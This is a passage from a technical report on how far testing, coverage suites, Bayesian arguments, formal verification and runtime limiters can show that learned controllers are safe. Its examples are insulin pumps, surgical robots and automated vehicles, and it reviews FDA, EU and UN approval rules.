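Fixing a failure also weakens the evidence, since a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures. After retraining a network, the tester should therefore restart the count of failure-free tests from zero. Even when the fixes work, progress slows. In one command-and-control system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, a less than fourfold increase that took almost twelve times as much testing.

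### How far would a car have to drive?

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Real cars won't have a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to demonstrate that rate.

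Commercial fleets have driven distances that were infeasible in 2016. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The total had reached 271 million miles by September, according to the Electrek report linked in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

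That is close to 275 million, but a death occurred during these miles. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was killed by another vehicle. The human benchmark counts every death regardless of fault, so this one counts too. One death raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars also drive only on mapped city roads, while the national rate covers every kind of road.

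The evidence on crashes in general is already strong. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, the robotaxis had about 64 crashes, while human drivers would have had about 200.

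### What earlier evidence adds

A tester rarely knows nothing about a controller before testing it, and Bayesian methods let her combine that knowledge with the results. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who brings no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. Prior evidence can raise these figures, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that evidence rather than on the test. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours. The observer essentially has to believe, before testing, that the system will achieve this.

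Conservative Bayesian methods limit the harm from an over-optimistic belief. The tester states only what she can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose she is confident, with probability θ, that the controller has no dangerous faults at all. In the worst case, the remaining probability sits just above b, the failure rate that she wants to rule out. After n failure-free tests, her confidence that the rate is no higher than b is then

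θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)ⁿ)

If a tester's prior belief θ is 90%, she needs about 0.75/b passed tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below b, a quarter of the usual 3/b. If θ is 50%, she needs 2.9/b, so the prior belief barely reduces the testing. For a bound of one failure per billion hours, she would still need about 85,000 years of testing with θ at 90%.

She also has to justify the 90%. Suppose her company's design method has produced a fault-free controller every time so far. Littlewood and Strigini assume no prior knowledge of the method's success rate and put the probability of another success after k successes in k attempts at (k + 1)/(k + 2), so she needs eight successes to reach 90%. Someone would have to establish that all eight controllers were fault-free, and the ninth would have to resemble them. That resemblance is hard to argue for a network trained on new data.

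### Why a covering suite gives no failure rate

The 3/n bound holds only for tests drawn at random. In *A Theory of Probabilistic Functional Testing*, Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall distinguish confidence from chosen tests, which depends on trusting the selection rule, from the numerical confidence that sampled tests give. A random sample gives information about other draws from the same distribution. The pump's eight tests were not drawn at random, so their results don't support the same inference about the days the suite leaves out. If the simulator always responds in the same way, running the suite 1,000 times gives 8,000 passes but no more information than the first eight.

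Randomly reassigning the suite's letters before each round helps only partly, because a clean record then bounds the failure rate only among shuffled orders. To bound the failure rate in use, the tester has to multiply that bound by the largest ratio of an order's frequency in use to its frequency under shuffling. If one of the 720 orders accounted for a tenth of real days with all six events, that ratio would be at least 72. She would also have to draw the doses and gaps within each order as they occur in use.

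A better way to combine coverage with sampling is to divide possible days into classes, such as days with and without the dose, set change and dropout in the fatal order. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of days in use and fails with probability fᵢ, then

failure rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The tester draws nᵢ random days from each class i. If fᵢ is the failure rate in that class, the chance that all the days pass is about e^−(n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …), so a clean record limits the sum in the brackets to about 3 with 95% confidence. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class she has tested least relative to wᵢ, its share of all days. The overall failure rate is then at most about 3 times the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

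Suppose she wants to show that the repaired pump fails on at most one day in a million. The dangerous class makes up one day in 1,500, so she needs 2,000 tests from that class and 2,998,000 from all the other days. The total is 3 million, the same as plain sampling would need, so dividing the days into classes saves no tests without further assumptions.

The classes help when conditions of use change. If a new sensor made the dangerous class ten times as common, the tester could keep her results, change the weights and add 18,000 tests of that class. Plain sampling from the new profile would require another 3 million tests. The old results are still valid only if the controller is as likely as before to fail on a day within each class. Importance sampling can find failures and estimate their rate with fewer runs, but it can't improve on the 3/n bound when nothing fails and the tester doesn't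 know where failures are likely.

The weights are least certain for the rarest classes. The figure of one day in 1,500 comes from multiplying separate rates for set changes, recent doses and dropouts. If users often changed the infusion set while they were also having sensor trouble, dropouts might follow one in five of these changes instead of one in fifty, and the class would be ten times as common. A class that never appears in 30,000 days of pump logs could still occur as often as once in 10,000 days, by the same 3/n rule. The calculation also omits any class that nobody has thought of.

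If the tester also assumes that every day in a class has the same result, however, a single pass shows that the whole class is safe. If that assumption holds, passing the covering suite proves that there are no failures, rather than only providing an estimate of their rate.

### Suites that prove correctness under an assumption

For a finite-state machine, the necessary assumption is that it has no more than m states. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and input determine both its output and its next state. Tsun Chow published a method in 1978 that proves, under this assumption, that the machine matches its specification.

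Consider a very small pump that receives only low (L) or normal (N) readings. Its specification has two states:

| State | Low reading | Normal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | No dose, move to waiting | Dose, stay ready |
| Waiting | No dose, stay waiting | No dose, move to ready |

Chow's method builds the tests as follows, with the machine reset to "ready" before each one:

1. Find an input sequence that reaches each state. "Ready" needs no input, and "waiting" needs L.
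2. Extend each sequence by every possible input, which gives L, N, LL and LN.
3. Find inputs whose outputs distinguish the states. Here a single N is enough, because only "ready" responds with a dose.
4. Add those inputs to the end of every sequence from steps 1 and 2, and drop any test that is only the beginning of a longer one.

This leaves three tests: NN, LLN and LNN. If the real pump has at most two states, passing them proves that it responds correctly to every sequence of readings, however long. The different responses to N show that the pump has two distinct states, so it can have no others. The tests also check the output of each transition, and the final N checks where the transition led.

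Suppose the pump has a third state, and a fault returns it to "ready" after three low readings in a row. The pump then gives a dose at the next normal reading, when it should wait. All three tests pass because none contains three low readings.

To allow for extra states, the method inserts every input sequence of up to one input per extra state before the distinguishing inputs. For one extra state, this gives six tests: NLN, NNN, LLLN, LLNN, LNLN and LNNN. LLLN exposes the fault. Two extra states need twelve tests, and ten need 3,072. With two possible inputs, the number of tests doubles for each extra state, because either input might lead to a hidden state. With the larger pump's six events, each extra state would multiply the number by six, so ten would multiply it by about 60 million.

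Ruling out long triggers takes many tests for the same reason. A controller that should have no memory needs nine extra states to track progress through a ten-step trigger. With six possible inputs, Chow's method then requires 6¹⁰ tests, one for every possible ten-step input sequence.

### How many states does a recurrent network have?

A recurrent network running on a computer has a finite number of states. If its hidden state consists of 64 numbers of 32 bits each, there are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 10⁶¹⁶, possible values, a bound too large to be useful in any test suite.

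Most networks probably use only a small part of this space, and researchers have tried to extract small state machines from trained networks. But the argument is circular if the evidence for a small machine is that it agreed with the network on a set of test sequences, because both the tests and the extracted machine would miss a state that only a long, unusual sequence can reach.

The designer can give a better justification by restricting the network's memory before training. A network that carries only three on–off values from step to step has at most eight states. For the two-input pump above, that leaves six extra states and takes 192 tests. The network also has to receive only the glucose band, because if it receives the exact reading, two "normal" readings can have different effects.

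The method also needs a complete specification, which a learned controller usually lacks, since engineers use learning partly because they can't write down the right dose for every history. They can still specify a small part of its behaviour, such as when it must give no insulin. Passing a suite like this would be strong evidence about that part, but not about what the insulin does in the body.

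### Proving the closed loop safe

Formal verification doesn't choose tests at all. It calculates with whole sets of states. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a common form of this:

1. Enclose all permitted starting states in boxes, where each box gives a range for every quantity.
2. Find the controller's action for each box.
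3. Use a model of the physical system to calculate a larger box that is certain to contain every state the system could pass through before the next step.
4. Split the boxes wherever the controller's action changes, then repeat.

For example, if glucose is between 100 and 110 and the model predicts that the controller's dose will lower it by 15 to 25, the next box runs from 75 to 95. If no box touches the unsafe set during the first H steps, the controller is safe for H steps from every permitted start. If the boxes at some step also all lie within those of the step before, it is safe indefinitely. The proof covers every order and timing of events that the model allows, which no finite set of sampled runs can do.

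The boxes also contain states that the real system can't reach, and this error can grow with each step. A safe controller may therefore fail verification. Better software can reduce the problem but not remove it, because no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable in sufficiently general systems that mix continuous physics with discrete switching.

Kresse and colleagues verified only small systems. Their method repaired unsafe controllers for three tasks: adaptive cruise control, two-dimensional docking and two-dimensional driving. The controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each, which makes verification much easier. Similar controllers have learned to move a simulated humanoid about as well as ordinary networks do, but that task wasn't among the three.

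When verification fails, their program searches backwards for an action that would have kept the system safe, changes the action in the relevant cells and rechecks the loop from the earliest affected step. The controller's response stays the same in every other cell, whereas retraining could change it anywhere.

A proof's conclusion can be false in practice if its model of the physical system is wrong. If a real patient's glucose fell by 40 when the model allowed at most 25, the true state would lie outside the box. Leaving an event out of the model is worse. If the model assumed that the pump's record of insulin was always correct, it would not include a set change that clears the record, and verification could then certify the original, dangerous pump. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a proof about ordinary software applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings,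 not to the product in the real world. In 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

Proofs and complete suites can still strengthen a statistical argument. Littlewood and Strigini call the chance that a system has no faults its "probability of perfection", the θ in the conservative Bayesian formula. A tester who is 90% sure of her model, and has a proof based on it, can use 90% for θ. For an order-covering suite, θ would be her confidence that no failure needs more than three events and that one test of each order is enough. The evidence doesn't support a high θ for a neural network.

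### Limits that override the controller

A designer can also reduce what the tests have to show by adding a runtime safety limit, a separate, simpler program that checks the network's actions before they take effect and replaces unsafe ones. As long as the limit works, the network can output a dangerous action without causing harm.

The benefit can be large. Suppose engineers have used 3,000 failure-free simulated days to show that the network makes a dangerous choice on at most one day in 1,000, and they judge that there is a 1% chance the limiter has any fault. Even if a faulty limiter failed every time the network did, the combined risk would be at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 days. Showing the same bound for the network alone would take 300,000 failure-free days.

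This calculation doesn't assume that two programs fail independently. That assumption would be unsafe. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. But the 1% has to cover every way the limiter could go wrong, including wrong information from the rest of the pump.

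For example, suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the limiter blocks any dose that would bring the expected final reading below 70. With a reading of 150 and one unit still active, it allows another 0.6 units. If an infusion-set change has cleared the record of that unit, the limiter counts no active insulin and allows 1.6 units. The total is then 2.6 units, enough to lower glucose to 20. The network and the limiter both fail because they rely on the same false record. A limiter that kept its own log of delivered insulin, which a set change couldn't erase, would have blocked the dose.

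The limiter also has to act early enough. Kresse and colleagues point out that blocking actions whose next state is unsafe isn't sufficient, because the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier. A car can be far from an obstacle and already going too fast to stop in time. Similarly, a limiter that stopped insulin only when glucose reached 60 would do nothing about the doses already in the body. The limiter has to keep the system out of every state from which harm is unavoidable, which again requires a model of the physical system to calculate those states.

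Overriding the network has its own risks. Stopping insulin for too long is dangerous in type 1 diabetes, so "no dose" isn't always a safe replacement. Frequent overrides can also lead the network into situations that did not occur in its training. The tester therefore has to run the network and the limiter together as well as separately.

An order-covering suite is well suited to testing the limiter. The limiter is ordinary code with a few branches, so the evidence that most failures need only a few conditions applies much better to it than to the network. Its most dangerous faults probably involve records that an event has cleared or left out of date, and the order of events determines when that happens.

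## How far can coverage support approval of medical controllers?

Passing an order-covering test suite can strengthen a manufacturer's application to sell a medical controller, but the main US and European rules don't require one. They require clinical data, a hazard analysis, and tests under difficult conditions. The manufacturer largely chooses those conditions, and a covering suite helps most with choosing them.

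### Which medical controllers are learned today?

Automated insulin delivery is in everyday use, but the systems on sale appear to run mostly on formulas and models that people designed. Some adapt, for example by re-estimating a user's daily insulin needs from past doses, but a fixed formula can do this. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, these systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise. MiniMed (2026) obtained US clearance in November for a pump that can give a correction dose every five minutes, but its fully closed-loop technology is still investigational. Beta Bionics (2026) had submitted a new dosing algorithm by September but was still waiting for clearance.

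Ventilators can adjust oxygen based on blood-oxygen readings, and anaesthesia machines can adjust drug doses based on brain activity. These controllers generally use rules or models of the body, and neural-network versions seem to be used only in research.

Surgeons directly control the surgical robots in ordinary use. Autonomous surgery is experimental. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites robots that have steered needles and made injections in the retina on their own.

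### What regulators ask for

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers devices that use sensor readings to control a patient's physiology, including those for automated insulin delivery, ventilation and anaesthesia. The guidance is final but not binding. It recommends testing under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, and during disturbances such as sensor dropouts, pump failures and changes in other treatments.

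The guidance also suggests checking all combinations of adjustable settings. A pump with five settings of ten values each has 100,000 combinations, so a manufacturer might propose a covering array instead. An array that covers all pairs of values needs at least 100 tests. The guidance doesn't mention covering arrays, and the manufacturer would have to justify using one.

Two other recommendations come closer to testing the order of events: manufacturers should consider how faults interact, and should check that switching between control modes doesn't disrupt treatment. But the guidance doesn't recommend listing the possible orders or measuring how many were tested.

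A good hazard analysis might find the invented pump's failure without any such list. The guidance suggests limiting the total drug delivered, including any the body has not yet responded to. A pump can apply this limit only if its record of active insulin is right, so an engineer should ask what could erase that record, which would lead her to the infusion-set change.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations for testing machine learning. Manufacturers should describe the model, its training and its data, and discuss their test plan with the agency in advance.

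FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) is also a binding rule, covering automated insulin control software that calculates doses and sends commands to a connected pump. Manufacturers must provide clinical data, show that intended users can operate the device safely, and trace every hazard to a safeguard they have tested.

One requirement in this rule almost tests the order of events. If a critical event such as a command or a blockage occurs while the devices are out of contact, the system must handle and log it correctly during and after the interruption. A tester could cut the connection, run all the critical events and then reconnect. A second run with the events in reverse order would mean that every pair had been tested in both orders, but the rule doesn't require the second run.

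FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 insulin algorithm under this rule. According to a summary republished by Innolitics, the system limits insulin delivery to a preprogrammed background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data, and resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives. This limit would have blocked the invented pump's large correction if the network had ordered it more than 20 minutes into the dropout. A tester would still need to check what happens when full automation resumes with a wrong insulin record.

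FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI in medical devices generally, including what an application should contain and how manufacturers should manage a model after its release. It is still a draft, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The same list includes guidance on surgical robots, which the agency had issued in draft a week earlier.

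The other document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers planned updates. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application and then make them without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application. Neither document is about the order of inputs, but a manufacturer could include in its plan a test suite that covers input orders and require every retrained network to pass it.

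In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class if they largely determine a patient's treatment, and an independent body must assess them before they go on sale. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk AI, which can include medical devices, to test against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand. Neither law requires coverage of input orders.

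### Simulated patients and real pumps

The closed-loop guidance allows tests on a computer model of the patient to replace or supplement animal and clinical studies. The agency had already accepted such a model for insulin in 2008, when it let a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova replace animal trials. The simulator contained 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. Manufacturers still had to run human trials afterwards.

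Even if those 300 had been a random sample of real patients, a controller that passed testing on all of them could still fail in 1% of patients, by the 3/n rule.

A simulator that ran each three-hour test in one second would take 60 hours to test all 720 orders of the pump's events on all 300 patients. But none of those 216,000 runs would reveal the failure if the simulator didn't reset the insulin record at a set change.

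Hardware-in-the-loop testing avoids this error by connecting the real device to a simulated patient. The tests run in real time, so the size of the suite matters again. With thirty simulated patients and ten test benches, the eight-test suite takes three days, while testing all 720 orders takes 270 days.

Either kind of test is only as reliable as its model of the patient. The guidance recommends comparing the model's predictions with data that weren't used to build it. For the hypothetical pump, those data should include overlapping insulin doses, because the failure depends on that overlap.

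Guided search has also exposed problems in insulin software. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues (2017) connected the actual software of an overnight controller to models of the body. Their search found traces that broke the safety requirements, and they used these to propose changes to the software. The controller was a conventional one already in clinical trials, so search can find problems even at that stage. The study doesn't show how search compares with covering orders.

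### A surgical robot that failed despite full coverage

Jiang and colleagues tested a simulated robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a small entry port. Each test began with the needle at a different pair of angles and a different depth. They divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells. They counted a run as a failure if the needle's tip entered forbidden tissue or the simulation crashed, and sorted the failures into seven patterns by the path the tip took.

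The table compares testing every cell once with random testing and with a genetic search, which favours starting positions like those that have already caused failures. The random and genetic figures combine four runs of 4,603 tests each, except for coverage, which is averaged across the runs.

| Method | Tests | Cells covered | Failures | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 of 7 |
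| Random testing | 18,412 | 52% | 624 | 6 of 7 |
| Genetic search | 18,412 | 12% | 16,477 | 7 of 7 |

Tests with full coverage missed four patterns, including one in which the needle left the eye safely, went back into the port and then hit forbidden tissue. Two starting positions in the same cell can therefore lead to different failures. Testing one glucose value to represent a whole band has the same weakness.

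The comparison is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because the other methods used 3.6 times as many tests. At the rates at which random testing found each pattern, 5,075 random tests would find three or four patterns on average, about as many as the grid found. The genetic search also started with information from earlier tests about risky positions. The study is good evidence that full coverage can miss kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that random testing finds more kinds per test.

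A second experiment compared two versions of the robot's controller. The earlier version had a rare defect that appeared only when two motors approached their limits, and the later version fixed it. In random tests, the defective version failed 3.33% of the time and the repaired one 3.39%, so the overall rates did not reveal the defect. The genetic search ran about 14 times as many tests near those limits and found failure rates of 91.3% for the defective version and 89.5% for the repaired one. A manufacturer that compares only overall failure rates before and after a software update could therefore miss an important change.

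The controller was conventional, and the grid covered starting positions rather than the order of inputs. Jiang and colleagues mention learned controllers only as future work, and point out that testing them would need more dimensions, such as the history of interactions.

### What the insulin pump's maker could claim

Suppose the maker of the invented pump changes the software so that a set change no longer clears the insulin record. It then runs the eight-test suite on the real pump with thirty simulated patients, and every test passes. The maker could make this claim:

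> Version 2 of the controller, running on the production pump, was tested on eight sequences of the same six events, spaced half an hour apart: a meal, exercise, a manual dose, a sensor recalibration, an infusion-set change and a sensor dropout. Together, the sequences include every possible order of any three events. The controller completed all eight with each of 30 simulated patients, and glucose did not fall below 54 mg/dL in any of the 240 runs.

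The maker should also run the original version through the same suite. If the original fails the two tests that contain the fatal order, the suite can detect the known failure, and the new version passing those tests is good evidence that the repair works under those conditions. If the original passes them too, the manual dose in the tests was probably too small to trigger the failure.

The claim doesn't indicate how often the pump will fail or establish that it is safe with other doses, timings or patients. The table lists what a reviewer would still need.

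| What the suite leaves open | Further evidence |
|---|---|
| Other doses and gaps between events | A guided search over doses and timings, starting from each of the eight orders |
| Triggers with four or more events, or with repeats | All 720 orders in a fast simulator that includes the insulin record, and further runs with repeated events |
| Dangerously high glucose | A second rule for failure, and tests long enough for glucose to rise |
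| Real patients' responses | Comparison with independent clinical data, then a clinical trial |
| The failure rate in use | Randomly drawn days, then monitoring after launch |
| Later versions of the network | The whole suite again after each retraining |

The oracle checks only for low glucose readings, so high glucose is easy to overlook. A controller that never gave any insulin of its own would probably pass all 240 runs, although it would be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes.

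A clinical trial tests a controller on real bodies and habits, but it includes few rare events. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes an early trial of a new MiniMed algorithm in which 24 adults went through three three-week phases, a total of 1,512 days of use. The invented pump's trigger occurs about once in 1,500 days, so a trial of this size would have a little under a two in three chance of including it. If no failures occurred, and each day counted as an independent test, the true rate could still be as high as one failure in about 500 days.

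Some failures may therefore appear only after the pump goes on sale. When the agency authorised the first controller of this kind, it warned that wrong or delayed dosing could still occur, including after devices lost contact, according to MobiHealthNews. The insulin rule allows the agency to require data collection after launch to look for rare harms.

Those data will help only if the pump logs the right events. The rule's minimum list includes commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, but not infusion-set changes. An investigator with such a log might see the dose and the dropout but not the set change between them. The closed-loop guidance recommends logging everything the user enters as well, which would include the set change if the user had to confirm it on the pump.

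## How far can coverage support approval of driving and flight controllers?

The maker of an insulin pump can list most of the events the device will encounter, but nobody can do this for a car, so a coverage figure for a driving system depends heavily on how the tester chose to describe the road. The rules for approving automated vehicles leave most of that description to the manufacturer.

### Describing a drive

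Testers usually describe a drive by the shape of the road, the weather, the other road users and what each of them does. The conditions in which the system is meant to work are its operational design domain. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *ComOpT*, present a tool that takes a list of such categories and a list of impossible combinations. Their simplified example has three kinds of weather, two kinds of road and three manoeuvres, and it rules out left turns on a straight road. That leaves 15 possible combinations, and nine tests are enough to cover every possible pair:

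| Weather | Drive straight on | Left turn | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| Rainy | T-junction | T-junction | Straight road |
| Cloudy | T-junction | T-junction | Straight road |

Each cell is one test and shows which road to use. The reduction in tests is small here, but ten categories with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and fewer than twenty tests can cover every pair of values from different categories.

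This table does not specify the order of events. Suppose each drive must also include six events: a car cuts in, the car in front brakes, a cyclist pulls out, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a parked car's door opens, and the satellite positioning drops out. The eight-test suite for the pump works here too, with the events renamed. Running all eight orders in each of the nine settings takes 72 runs, and every order of three events then occurs with every possible pair of conditions. Running all 720 orders in all 15 settings would take 10,800. Running just one order in each of the nine settings would take nine runs, but some orders might then occur only in sunshine.

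### What a list of events leaves out

Suppose a car cuts in ahead of the test car and then brakes. Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake equally hard, but the test car starts braking half a second later, so it needs a gap of at least 10 metres (20 × 0.5) to avoid a crash. It stops in time if the gap is 12 metres but crashes if the gap is 8 metres. Both runs have the same order of events, cut-in then braking, so a test suite that contains only the 12-metre run still covers that order.

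Listing each manoeuvre as a single event also misses overlaps, such as the other car starting to brake halfway through its cut-in. The tester can allow for this by listing the start and end of each manoeuvre as separate events and forbidding any end before its start. This raises the number of possible orders from two to six for two manoeuvres, and from six to 90 for three. A three-way suite built this way must include a run in which the cut-in starts, the braking starts and the cut-in ends, in that order.

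ComOpT reduces each run to a list such as "lane-following, lane change to the right, lane-following". If a changed run's list matches an earlier one, ComOpT doesn't explore that run further, even if the car had half as much room as in the earlier run.

The tool also splits every route into single junctions and stretches of road and tests each one separately, on the grounds that any longer route is a chain of these pieces. The map does divide this way, but a controller reaches the second junction with the speed, lane position and memory it has from the first. Li and colleagues found one problem that depends on this order, in which the Apollo driving system sometimes failed to make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first.

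Testers can recover some of the lost detail by using a covering array to choose a band for each parameter, then drawing exact values within it according to how common they are on real roads. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes this approach and a further step that groups similar values and tests only the centre of each group. Grouping reduces the number of runs but favours typical values, so the 8-metre gap could easily fall into a group centred on 11 metres and go untested.

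### Tests of vehicle electronics and driving software

In *Robustness Testing of Real-Time Automotive Systems Using Sequence Covering Arrays*, Becci, Dhadyalla and colleagues (2013) used order-covering suites to test an automotive electronic system connected to a simulated vehicle. They fed it unusual sequences of user actions, then ran an ordinary functional test. Some sequences led to unexpected events, shifts in timing or altered values in that final test.

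The method needs an oracle only for the final test, so the tester doesn't have to work out the right response to every odd sequence. This suits electronics that should return to normal once the user stops pressing buttons, but it works less well for a learned driving controller, because a car that swerved into the next lane during the sequence and then recovered would pass.

Li and colleagues tested Apollo in a simulated part of San Francisco. They used pairwise coverage to choose 15 combinations of conditions and ran each with three sets of values. Of the 45 runs, 39 showed some problem, such as harsh braking, but five (11%) involved a collision or near-collision. Their tool then altered the runs by adding vehicles timed to reach a chosen point slightly before the test car. Of the 273 altered runs, 130 (48%) involved a collision or near-collision.

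The search found most of the dangerous cases. The array may have supplied a good variety of starting points, but Li and colleagues didn't compare it with 15 combinations picked at random. They also don't say how many of the collisions a good driver could have avoided. Some may have been unavoidable, because the tool steers other vehicles toward the car.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that other teams have used three-way test suites for lane changes and combinatorial tests to recheck driving software after a change. Rechecking is probably the better use for a learned controller, because the whole suite has to be run again after every retraining.

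### A learned stunt manoeuvre

In a J-turn, a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a learned policy for J-turns, in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*. G-Maneuver had a reported success rate of 90.11%, but its developers had evaluated it only on dry asphalt and from one starting state.

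G-Maneuver is simpler than most learned controllers in this report. Training sets a schedule of five phases that always come in the same order, with fixed commands in each phase and rules for when to switch. The study therefore tests timing and conditions, not the order of inputs.

The team ran a simulator with every combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the car started, four reverse speeds at which it began to steer, three heading changes at which it stopped spinning, two times of day, and three lengths of time for which the run continued afterwards. This gave 1,152 trials. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of 180 and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the time the controller handed back control. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed.

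Chandra Shekar and colleagues then asked how much of this an adaptive method could find with fewer trials. They replayed it on the recorded results:

1. Run every combination of the lowest and highest settings in each kind of weather (128 trials).
2. Where a pass and a fail differ in only one setting, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the two are neighbours (60 trials).
3. Try central settings, in case something different happens in the middle (32 trials).
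4. Test every neighbour of each trial that passed (411 trials).

The second and fourth steps repeat until they add nothing new. The method stopped after 631 trials, or 55% of the grid, having found 181 of the 195 passes and 450 of the 957 failures. Drawing 631 trials at random would have found about 524 failures on average, but only about 107 passes. The adaptive method is worse than chance at finding failures but much better at mapping where the controller works. That aim is sensible here because five trials in six fail and the team needed safe settings for tests on a real car. A tester who only wanted to know whether the controller had a problem could have used a pairwise array, which needs at least 16 trials here and would almost certainly have contained several failures.

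An assessor should not accept the study's coverage index at face value. It averages the share of each parameter's settings that appear in at least one trial, and the adaptive method scored 100%. Four trials could also score 100%, because no parameter has more than four settings. Even after 631 trials, the method had never combined a reverse speed of 18 metres per second with a heading change of 90 degrees, so it had not covered every pair of settings. A second measure, the share of the boundary between passes and failures that the method had tested, was 92.8% and revealed the gap. But calculating it required the results of the whole grid, which a tester would not normally have.

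The drop from 90% to 17% also needs care, because its size depends largely on which settings went into the grid. Two of the six parameters are the controller's own switching thresholds, which the team moved away from their trained values, and half of the threshold combinations never passed. The best combination passed 54 of 96 trials. All 24 of its trials with the shortest wait failed, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. Without those 24, its pass rate is 75%. The results still support the main point that testing under training conditions gave too favourable a picture.

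The oracle mattered just as much. The simulator's own scoring rule ranked one pair of thresholds best, with a 54% success rate, although the controller never completed the turn with them. The rule counted a success when the car coasted around the turn after the controller had handed back control.

The team also made two J-turns with a real car, at about 6 metres per second. Both came within 10 degrees of a half-turn, as the simulator had predicted. But in the simulated runs the sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulator seems reliable for how far the car turns but not for the forces on it, so failures that depend on those forces remain largely untested.

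### What the road standards require

Chandra Shekar and colleagues distinguish the standard ISO 26262, which covers harm from hardware and software faults, from ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform badly although nothing in them is broken. ISO 21448 fits a learned controller, which can fail on a wet road because it was never trained on one. In that standard's terms, the wet road is a triggering condition.

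ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult group, and developers have to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests built from a covering array can reveal some of these, such as a dangerous combination of rain, a cut-in and a lost position signal that nobody had thought of. The array only combines conditions that the developers have listed, so the tests can't reveal a condition missing from that list.

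UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. None of these three documents sets a coverage percentage that every vehicle must reach.

The United Nations rules on automated driving take the same approach. A UN forum voted for them in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, but the main regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in a 1958 agreement of the draft, Regulation No. 185. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot start before the end of January 2027. The forum added the same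 rules to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Those countries still have to write the rules into their own law. China has also published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

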